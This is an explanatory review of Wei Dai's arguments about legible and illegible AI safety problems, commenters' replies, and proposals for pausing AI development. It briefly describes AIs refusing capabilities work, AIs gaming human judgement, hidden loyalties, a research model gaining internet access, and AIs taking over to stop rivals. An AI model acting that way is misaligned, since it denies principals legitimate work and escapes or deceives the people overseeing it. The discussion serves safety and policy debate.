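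Making the illegible problem legible helps greatly in the first case, because leaders would then wait for both solutions, and in this example researchers are certain to solve the illegible problem by year 20. But leaders who were always going to deploy in year 10 will still do so, and the chance of success improves only if the publicity helps researchers work faster. Both halves of Dai's advice therefore depend on leaders waiting until the problems they understand are solved. If leaders don't wait, solving legible problems does no harm, but making other problems legible is much less useful than solving them.

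Several commenters expected leaders to ignore legible problems. One called Dai's premise "the halt assumption" and pointed out that nobody powerful was stopping even though unsolved alignment problems were already obvious. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy even an AI that, as far as anyone could show, had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third blamed the habits of the software industry, which has rushed releases since it stopped shipping programs on CDs, because companies can fix bugs after users find them.

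The Pentagon's contract is weak evidence about how leaders would treat a risk of extinction. Grok's offensive output was embarrassing, but nobody expected Grok to cause extinction, and leaders might be more careful with an AI that could. The worry about competition is more serious because it applies even to leaders who are frightened, since a rival may deploy first if their company waits.

Dai replied that his critics could replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", meaning problems that would make a company hold an AI back. His conclusion would then apply only to work on those problems. This change rescues the argument but makes it much narrower. Dai's examples of problems that hold up deployment are political "wokeness" at xAI and, at most companies, an AI that openly says it wants to cause human extinction or that helps terrorists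 build biological weapons. Many alignment researchers work on none of these. Dai's objection may not apply to their work, because companies don't care enough about the problems they study to hold back an AI over them.

One reader said the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting against AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats. This is a worrying conclusion to draw from such a short argument, because these weapons could kill huge numbers of people. A lack of protection might delay an AI system's release, but the delay would make up for that danger only if leaders really did wait and researchers used the time to work on other dangers.

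Another commenter pointed out that research on a legible problem doesn't have to make AI look safer. If attackers keep finding ways to get forbidden answers out of AIs, and every defence fails, publishing the results gives regulators a reason for caution. So it would be more accurate to say that *apparently solving* a legible problem brings deployment forward. Dai's definition allows for this, since he counts a problem as open if it looks unsolved to the people in charge. A different commenter observed that an AI could also cause a disaster while its developers are still training or testing it, which delaying its release wouldn't prevent.

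### Is legible work useful for other reasons?

Dai anticipated an objection from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dai expected Christiano to say that some illegible problems can't be solved until certain legible ones are. For example, people may need to practise on present models before they can learn how to align AIs much more capable than themselves. In that case, RLHF would be worth developing even if it also speeds up deployment.

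Dai questioned how far the harder problem depends on the easier one, and how promising the current approaches to it are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. This reply is stronger for some problems than others. Someone can study metaethics without training a model, but it's hard to see how anyone could learn to supervise a powerful AI without supervising weaker ones.

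A related objection is that problems become easier to solve as they become legible. One commenter thought the most valuable time for safety research was probably just before AIs become dangerous, when researchers can demonstrate a failure in a real system and test their fixes. On this view, it would be perverse to abandon a problem then because leaders had noticed it. Dai had compared problems "all else being equal", including how easy they are to work on, but the commenter's point is that legible problems are usually easier. The objection is weaker for philosophical problems, since a laboratory demonstration won't show which theory of ethics is true.

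Dai accepts that he may come to advise against work he once favoured. If someone makes an illegible problem legible while other problems remain illegible, he argues, direct work on it may start to do harm, so organisations should be ready to change direction. Another commenter replied that problems usually become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem is a good way to help others understand it.

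John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of Dai's conclusion for a different reason. He worried less that work on legible problems would bring deployment forward than that it would make the illegible problems worse. His main example was RLHF. Because raters reward whatever looks good to them, obvious faults may disappear while hidden ones become harder to find. This could do harm even if it doesn't change when leaders deploy. If, in the case above where they deploy in year 10 regardless, the extra work also cuts the chance of solving the illegible problem from 50 to 30 percent, the chance of success falls from 30 to 24 percent.

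Wentworth was suspicious of Dai's reasoning because it has the form "if we improve something, other people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it". He said the standard answer to such arguments is that "good things are good", though he didn't necessarily endorse that answer. Dai asked whether he was equally suspicious of the argument against making AI more capable. Wentworth said that argument relied less on other people's mistakes, because capabilities research directly builds a dangerous thing. Dai answered that even a very capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, and that people who build such systems also say that good things are good.

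Dai is right that both arguments depend on how other people respond, but the responses aren't equally predictable. Companies will almost certainly use a method that makes their AIs more capable. Dai's critics dispute whether companies would have kept waiting without a particular safety result.

### Was the idea new?

Dai invited readers to send him earlier statements of the argument. After the post became very popular and nobody had sent one, he concluded that humans are terrible at strategic thinking. People had been seriously discussing the danger of advanced AI for two or three decades, and apparently none of them had written down a simple consideration that should affect which problems everyone works on. Yet humans had invented the general number field sieve, a very intricate method for factoring large numbers. Another commenter suggested that people can miss an easy step in reasoning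 while managing several very hard ones because there are far more possible steps than specialists to try them.

A commenter called interstice thought the logic was already implicit in what people were doing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for example, had switched from research to outreach, which is an attempt to make known dangers legible to the public. Dai replied that people who leave the reasoning implicit can't explain it to anyone else and may apply it badly. He thought MIRI was concentrating too much on the one danger of a misaligned AI taking over. If someone then announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep holding AI back, even though many illegible problems would remain.

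Another commenter pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris chooses projects by imagining a company about to deploy a transformative AI and asking what research done now would improve its plans. The commenter thought Shlegeris was already looking for problems that companies overlook, and that he differs from Dai mainly about which problems those are. Researchers who work on present-day models may think the problems they study are illegible to executives. They may also expect leaders to notice more problems without help as AIs become more capable and misbehave in public.

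If that's the real disagreement, Dai has a fairly good case on philosophy. When a chatbot encourages somebody's delusions, newspapers will report it and executives will hear about it. But an AI with a subtly mistaken theory of value might please its users for years, and the mistake may never cause an incident that exposes it to everyone.

### Status and power

Many readers wanted examples of illegible problems. Dai had deliberately left them out because most people would fail to understand a truly illegible problem or would deny that it was real, and the discussion would get stuck there. Five days later he gave in and published *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* (2025), which has 25 main entries. Some are philosophical problems from his earlier lists, and others are faults in particular proposals, including his own updateless decision theory. A third group concerns how human nature might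 interact with powerful AI, and two of its entries are easy to explain to someone who has never read metaethics.

The first is that morality may be partly a product of status games. Dai thinks these often amplify random aspects of what people value, with frightening results. In a village that admires fasting, for example, somebody who fasts for a day earns respect until everyone does it, and then it takes two days to stand out. The villagers may come to believe sincerely that longer fasts are better, without having discovered any reason to think so, and punish anyone they catch eating. A neighbouring village that happened to admire hospitality would end up with a completely different morality. Hunger limits how far the fasting can go, but a powerful AI that learned the village's values and enforced them might remove limits of that kind.

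Values that people hold for the sake of status can still be right. Some people who campaigned against slavery probably enjoyed being admired for it, and they were right. But status motives make it riskier to assume that people will reach better values if an AI gives them what they want and lets them keep arguing. The problem is also unusually hard to make legible. Dai has pointed out that talking about status tends to lower one's own, since nobody wants to admit to holding a moral view in order to win a status game. He thinks people may go on ignoring this part of morality whatever progress they make in technology or philosophy.

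The other problem is that power corrupts people, or reveals what they were already like. Dai classes this as a distributional shift, the machine learning term for a system meeting conditions unlike those it was trained in. An AI that drives well in California, for example, may fail in snow. Human values developed among people who depended on one another and could usually resist mistreatment. AI may give some people total control over a space colony, or over a vast virtual world whose inhabitants can't leave or complain, and someone who has always been kind to neighbours might not be kind to people under that control.

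The choice of safeguard depends a good deal on whether power corrupts people's values or reveals them. If power corrupts good values, an AI could be told to follow what its owner wanted before gaining power and to refuse any later changes. If power reveals values that were there all along, the owner's earlier kindness was partly fear of other people, and a record of the owner's "true" values would preserve the cruelty. It would then be better to stop anyone from getting that much power, however decent they seem.

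### Could these problems wait?

A persistent critic in the comments on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* thought most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until after advanced AI arrives, if the AI is corrigible, meaning it lets people correct it. Dai replied by linking to his concerns about morality. People can also "correct" a corrigible AI when it's right, and the critic conceded that public pressure might make them do so.

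The critic proposed raising living standards everywhere, developing a test of philosophical competence, searching worldwide for talent, and isolating the people selected from public pressure. To keep them honest, somebody could set up 20 separate groups, pick one at random, and act on its conclusions only after 30 years. Another commenter thought the plan was open to corruption and unlikely to be popular. The plan also needs outside judges who can rank philosophers by competence, and Dai doubts anyone knows how to do that.

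The critic made a better point about importance. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can describe how it would lead to catastrophe, perhaps it's illegible because it wouldn't lead to one. The critic called such problems "terminally illegible" and suggested recording how many hours people had spent looking for a plausible disaster. This seems a reasonable test for questions about influencing universes much larger than our own. Concerns about status and power easily pass it, since history has many examples of fanatics and tyrants.

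Others doubted that leaders lacked understanding. Under *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one commenter argued that companies wouldn't use a complete solution to metaethics even if they were given one, because the market rewards something else. Many of the founders and early investors had been very worried about AI safety, and their companies were racing anyway. A second commenter answered that the heads of these companies would certainly accept a way to keep control of their AIs, since they would die with everyone else if they lost it. That's plausible, but it doesn't cover problems like power, where the person who makes the mistake may benefit from it.

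Dai was unsure how much of the trouble came from mistakes and how much from real conflicts of interest. He suggested that people should be uncertain even about how selfish to be, and that under this uncertainty it's a mistake to grab power in a way that puts everyone else at risk. He agreed that markets were definitely a problem, and thought that international agreements or government bans would have to override them. But he rejected the first commenter's proposal to spread control of AI more widely, because the new owners would still compete with each other and probably wouldn't care more about metaethics than the heads of AI companies do.

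Dai felt some hopelessness about making all 25 problems legible to everyone who matters. His writing had reached few people outside the forum LessWrong. He thought a successful book could help a lot, but he didn't want to write one by hand and planned to see how far an AI could get in drafting one from his old posts. He also hoped that future AI advisers, if they were good enough at philosophy, might understand the problems and explain them to leaders.

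His other suggestion came out of a conversation with a commenter, Will Petillo, who had asked about society's filters for what counts as a "real problem". Leaders might not need to understand each problem if they could be persuaded that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. It would then be reckless to deploy an AI just because every problem on their own list looked solved. This is much easier to explain than metaphilosophy, but a general warning doesn't help a leader judge when it is safe to go ahead. A company under pressure from its rivals may also find it easier to dismiss than a specific danger. Past cases would make the warning more convincing. Dai's critic had asked for problems that once seemed esoteric and later turned out to be obviously important, and hadn't noticed many after a quick look through the list. Dai says that some of the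 problems on it have become more legible, perhaps partly because of his efforts.

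## The case for slowing AI development by decades

Dai wants a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or large slowdown in developing more capable AI. He thinks leaders who accept that there are dangers nobody can yet see should probably wait several decades. He traces his argument for a pause back to 2004.

### From 2004 to 2025

Dai describes himself as the first person to argue for pausing AI because of the technical difficulty of making it safe, and cites writing from 2004 and 2011. The 2004 text was a message to the SL4 mailing list about the organisation that later became MIRI, which planned to build a friendly AI itself. In a passage that Dai quotes in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), he suggested that the organisation might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and planning for intelligence amplification (making people smarter), but he didn't call for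 a pause.

The 2011 text, a post on LessWrong, comes much closer. Dai argued that humans seem just barely clever enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and that it would be surprising if building a friendly one took exactly as much intelligence. If it takes more, people of today's ability will probably build the unfriendly kind first. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they had grown up.

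The claim to be first applies only to Dai's reason for slowing AI development, which was that he doubted people could make the AI itself safe. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had already called for a halt to research on genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he meant AI), because he thought nobody could build safe defences against them in time.

Yudkowsky had already considered putting human intelligence amplification first and tentatively rejected it. He argued that if AI is much harder than amplification, working on friendly AI does no harm, and if AI is easier, waiting could be fatal. Dai replied that unfriendly AI might be about as hard as amplification, and friendly AI much harder. In that case, trying to build friendly AI would take resources from amplification and help unfriendly AI arrive first.

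In 2025 Dai argued that MIRI's plan, which it had long since given up, had been a bad one even given what people knew at the time. He said that MIRI was relying on its own metaethics, and that a small team working fast and in secret could never be confident of having found every illegible problem. He also objected that success would have given a few people enormous power, which most of the world wouldn't have agreed to, and that the plan encouraged others to join the race and made it hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention. Most of these objections would hold even if alignment turned out to be technically easy, so Dai thinks they apply to AI companies today.

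Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the case for MIRI's plan had only ever been that every alternative was worse. He argued that any other project that built superintelligence, even a democratic one, would also be guessing about metaethics and would leave somebody with great power. He wanted people to try to delay superintelligence but expected somebody to build it eventually, and he understood Yudkowsky's view at the time to be that the world could gain an extra decade or two at most. Byrnes's challenge is fair, because the faults Dai found in MIRI's plan support a pause only if a long one is possible.

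### Three problems that may need decades

In autumn 2025 MacAskill published *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's). He wanted effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to put more work into problems that AI would bring even if it never took over. Dai replied that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, people probably won't be able to reduce all of these risks to an acceptable level, and he gave three examples.

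The first was AI welfare. To know whether an AI is suffering, we may need to understand consciousness, which is a hard philosophical problem. One commenter thought we already had most of the answer. On this view, a physical system has an experience to the extent that a short computer program could translate a description of the system into a description of the experience. Dai asked how anyone would write down every possible experience, or tell the good ones from the bad. The result would also depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one may be long in another. The commenter suggested that a life is bad if it includes a preference to be dead. Dai answered that evolution could have given us both a desire to live and lives that are bad for us overall. If he's right, an AI's wish to keep running wouldn't show that it was happy.

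The second was concentration of power. Dai worries that AGI, or an economy that runs on it, may favour concentration so strongly that there is no good solution. For example, a dictator with enough AIs might no longer need soldiers and workers to cooperate.

The third example was persuasion. To defend people against manipulation by AIs, somebody has to distinguish good arguments from merely convincing ones, and Dai thinks this may require solving metaphilosophy. Judging by metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics, he expects that to take at least several decades. Of the examples, this one most clearly supports a pause of that length. It's not obvious how researchers would use thirty years to work on concentration of power, and if that problem has no good solution, a pause would only postpone it. A commenter made a similar point about getting those who act on our behalf to serve our interests,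 a problem people have been trying to solve for centuries.

Dai also worried that the movement MacAskill wanted to build could make it harder to reach a consensus for a pause. People tend to be overconfident about their own ideas, and if a movement gives them jobs and status for having promising approaches to these problems, they may be reluctant to admit that the approaches won't work in time. Dai therefore wanted the movement to say from the start that its problems might not be solvable without a pause. This seems easy and sensible, but a movement for a pause would also give people jobs and status, and they might be slow to notice if AI turned out to be safer than they had thought.

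### How much is extra time worth?

MacAskill objected to how Dai had framed the goal, preferring to ask how much good each extra bit of time would do rather than whether it would bring a risk down to an acceptable level. He imagined a software-only intelligence explosion lasting N months, in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing more or better chips. He thought the value of lengthening it was at least as concave as log N, meaning that extra time is worth less the longer the explosion already lasts. With a logarithm, every doubling adds the same value, so going from 6 months to 1 year would be worth as much as going from 10 years to 20, and would be far easier to achieve.

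MacAskill suspected that the real curve flattens even faster, because research usually has diminishing returns and there is nothing more to gain once people have completely solved a problem. He also thought that even short pauses would help by giving people time to adjust.

Dai said his original point didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why later years might be worth more than MacAskill thought. The most important is that a near-ideal future may require people to solve many problems, and failing at any one of them could lose most of the value. He compared f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with f(x)⁴. If x is read as years of pause, f(x) is the chance of solving one problem, which starts at one half, with the chance of failure halving every ten years. f(x)⁴ is then the chance of solving four independent, equally hard problems.

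| Years of pause | One problem (f) | Four problems (f⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

With one problem, each extra year is worth less than the one before, but with four, each is worth more than the last until year 10 and less after that. Early on, solving one problem does little good because the other three will probably cause failure anyway. With eight problems, the turning point would come at year 20. This also answers MacAskill's point about problems having an upper limit. The chance of success can never exceed 1, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but it can get steeper for a decade or two first.

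Under f⁴, going from 6 months of delay to 1 year adds about 0.01, while going from 10 years to 20 adds 0.27. The function f also rises more over the later doubling (0.125 against 0.016), even though it is concave throughout, because it is less concave than a logarithm. The dispute therefore can't be only about whether the curve is convex (getting steeper). The later doubling also covers twenty times as much time. Per year of delay, f rises more in the earlier period (0.033 against 0.0125), and only f⁴ rises more in the later one (0.027 against 0.019).

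Dai's point holds even if MacAskill is right about each problem separately. Suppose the chance of solving any one problem is 30 percent after six months and rises by ten percentage points with every doubling of the time. The first doubling, to one year, raises the chance of solving all four by about 1.75 percentage points, while the doubling from 10 years to 20 raises it by about 19, roughly eleven times as much.

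The argument's weakest assumption is that people have to solve every problem. One commenter on Dai's work thought that trade between people with different values could secure 80 or 90 percent of the future's value even if they never settled their philosophical disagreements. In that case, f⁴ greatly understates what a short delay could achieve. MacAskill is less optimistic and has put the future's expected value, if humanity survives, at 5 to 10 percent of what it could be. Dai, who is about as pessimistic but reluctant to give a number, was surprised that someone with this view didn't want to pause AI development immediately.

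MacAskill and Dai were also measuring different kinds of periods. MacAskill's N is the length of a period when AIs are doing a huge amount of research, so doubling it from six months to a year could double the total thinking ever done about these problems. Dai's x is the number of years in which AI development has stopped or slowed and humans may be doing most of the work. Both curves could be roughly right if AIs can do useful work on these problems.

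Dai's other two reasons were about what might happen during a long pause. One was human intelligence enhancement, with each new generation of enhanced people speeding up the work. Children take about two decades to become researchers, so this could help only if the pause were long. Byrnes had objected to enhancement on the grounds that today's geniuses have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI, and that having more of them would speed up both. This objection is strong if there is no pause, but weaker if a pause holds, because much of the dangerous work would be off limits.

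The last reason was that people might at some point understand enough to make a good decision about AI, such as holding back until the overall risk is acceptable. The progress just before that threshold would then be worth far more than any earlier progress. This is possible, but the threshold could also come early. If six months of frightening evidence were enough to convince governments, that would support MacAskill's preference for short delays.

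### Could AIs do the work sooner?

MacAskill saw several ways to make progress without slowing AI development. Developers could train AIs specifically for these problems, so that AIs start making progress on them months earlier. Others could make sure that people use the AIs this way and that the most important decision-makers listen to the results. To make an AI-assisted coup less likely, companies could agree to build AIs that obey the law, and auditors could check the AIs for hidden loyalties.

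Dai thought that having AIs work on the problems could backfire badly because an AI may find it easier to game our judgement than to make real progress, which is also why he distrusts human feedback on philosophy. He noted that researchers who use language models to grade other models in training seem to run into the same problem constantly. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the AIs' results. His reply is strong for metaphilosophy but weak for coups, since an auditor can look for a hidden loyalty without a theory of good reasoning.

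Another participant set out the argument that we should compare AIs with the people who would be in charge, not with the best human philosophers. Claude arguably already reasons better about philosophy than the US president or the general public. Dai answered that AIs might give very different answers to different people, and wondered what Grok was telling Elon Musk about philosophy. His worry is reasonable, because an owner who can choose between AI advisers, or retrain one, may end up with an adviser that agrees with him.

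### Pause now or later?

Even people who want a pause disagree about when it should start. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought a pause might do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with the problems, so he would choose an international pause starting in two years over one starting now. He thought the world had a limited ability to pause, because irresponsible developers might catch up during one and because people alive today want to survive, which advanced AI might help them do. He also thought that pausing soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing useful, and that the public may not support another pause if it sees one achieve nothing.

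Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since a first could set a precedent and establish the mechanisms for later ones. He would use the first pause to work on metaphilosophy, and to persuade companies to consider building AIs that are uncertain about morality and want to do what is actually right. He was also concerned that the AIs available to help at the start of Davidson's later pause would be the wrong kind, because he expects AI to lag at philosophy. Davidson replied that AIs had so far been pretty good at philosophy and strategy. He also thought a slowdown might be better than a full stop of the same total length, since developers could fix alignment problems as they appeared.

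A later pause may also be harder to arrange. Dickens (2026) accepts in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that an early pause would be hard to negotiate and enforce, but thinks waiting makes it harder. Davidson agreed that quibbling over the date could be harmful if it made any pause less likely, and he supported efforts to bring one closer.

The proposed delays vary widely in length. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, proposes that experts define in advance what marks the start of an intelligence explosion. When AI reaches that point, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention. A one-month pause would barely change the numbers in Dai's example, but it is meant to give governments time to negotiate, and they could agree to a longer one.

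Kokotajlo, Dai's co-author on the 2019 list, described a more ambitious plan in an interview by Rodriguez and Cox. He wants to replace the intelligence explosion with AI research at a more ordinary pace. The United States would regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. Because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, he expects an American slowdown to slow China too.

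### What exists in late 2026

Actual pauses have been much shorter. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (2026) reports that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. A twenty-year pause would be more than 600 times as long. The episode shows that a company will stop for a danger it understands, but OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart. It also built a system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, a small example of the machinery Dai hopes a first pause would leave in place.

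On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

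The proposal resembles what Dai wants, since it ties AI development to safety rather than to a date. But if safety counts as adequate when the AI obeys its owners and doesn't help terrorists, companies could pass every limit without anyone having made progress on consciousness or metaphilosophy.

The SAFE AI Act would let the US government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It is still a discussion draft in Congress, with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if it passed in January 2027, they wouldn't start until the middle of 2028.

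One commenter told Dai that a usefully long pause was never going to happen. The commenter had believed this since the early 1990s, and expected at most a "speed bump" even if everybody agreed that a pause was a good idea. Byrnes gave a reason for such pessimism, that superintelligence may need new ideas more than it needs a lot of computing power. It is much harder for governments to stop people from having ideas for thirty years than to count chips. Kaplan partly supports this. He writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

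Dai's example shows how much feasibility matters. Under f⁴, a one-year pause adds about 0.02 to the chance of success and a twenty-year pause adds 0.52, or 28 times as much. So a campaigner who could work for only one should choose the one-year pause if it was more than 28 times as likely to happen. Somebody as pessimistic as the commenter could easily believe that, though campaigning for a long pause may also make a short one more likely.

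### Asking AIs to help bring about a pause

When someone asked Dai what he would do with a billion dollars of AI labour if there were no pause, he said he would want good strategic advice, meaning sound high-level judgments about what should be done, such as whether to slow AI development. Dai had come to think that humans were as bad at these judgments as at philosophy. If an AI was good at them, he could ask it what questions he should be asking and what else to do with the money.

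He developed the idea in *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (February 2026). AIs that were good enough at strategy might realise that they weren't yet good enough at alignment or philosophy to keep improving themselves safely. They could then help people arrange a global pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AIs better at philosophy, but now feared this was too hard. He thinks strategy may be easier to teach because the goal is clearer and it builds on the ordinary planning that companies already train AIs to do.

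Others had suggested that AIs should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai thought AIs might not see the need to refuse, just as many human researchers don't, and that companies could easily train the refusals away. In his version, AIs would instead use advice and persuasion, working alongside humans who want their help.

If the AIs aren't aligned, making them better at strategy would help them take over. Dai acknowledges this risk and recommends the approach only to people who are fairly confident that AIs of roughly human ability will be aligned. His own objection to MacAskill also applies here. Strategic advice, like philosophy, gets little feedback from reality, so an AI could learn to give advice that only sounds wise. If we couldn't tell such advice from good advice, it would be strange to trust the AI to persuade people to pause.

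One commenter doubted that the obstacle was a lack of competence. The commenter argued that many people already realise that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the rest of the world, and expected that AIs that managed to stop it would mostly do so by taking over. Another worried that companies would train AIs to underestimate the risks of more capable AI. A more hopeful commenter thought that sound advice might be decisive if an AI gave it impartially to everyone involved. Such advice would help most where each company or government would stop if it believed the others would too. But they would all have to trust the advice, and each would probably trust a rival's AI least.
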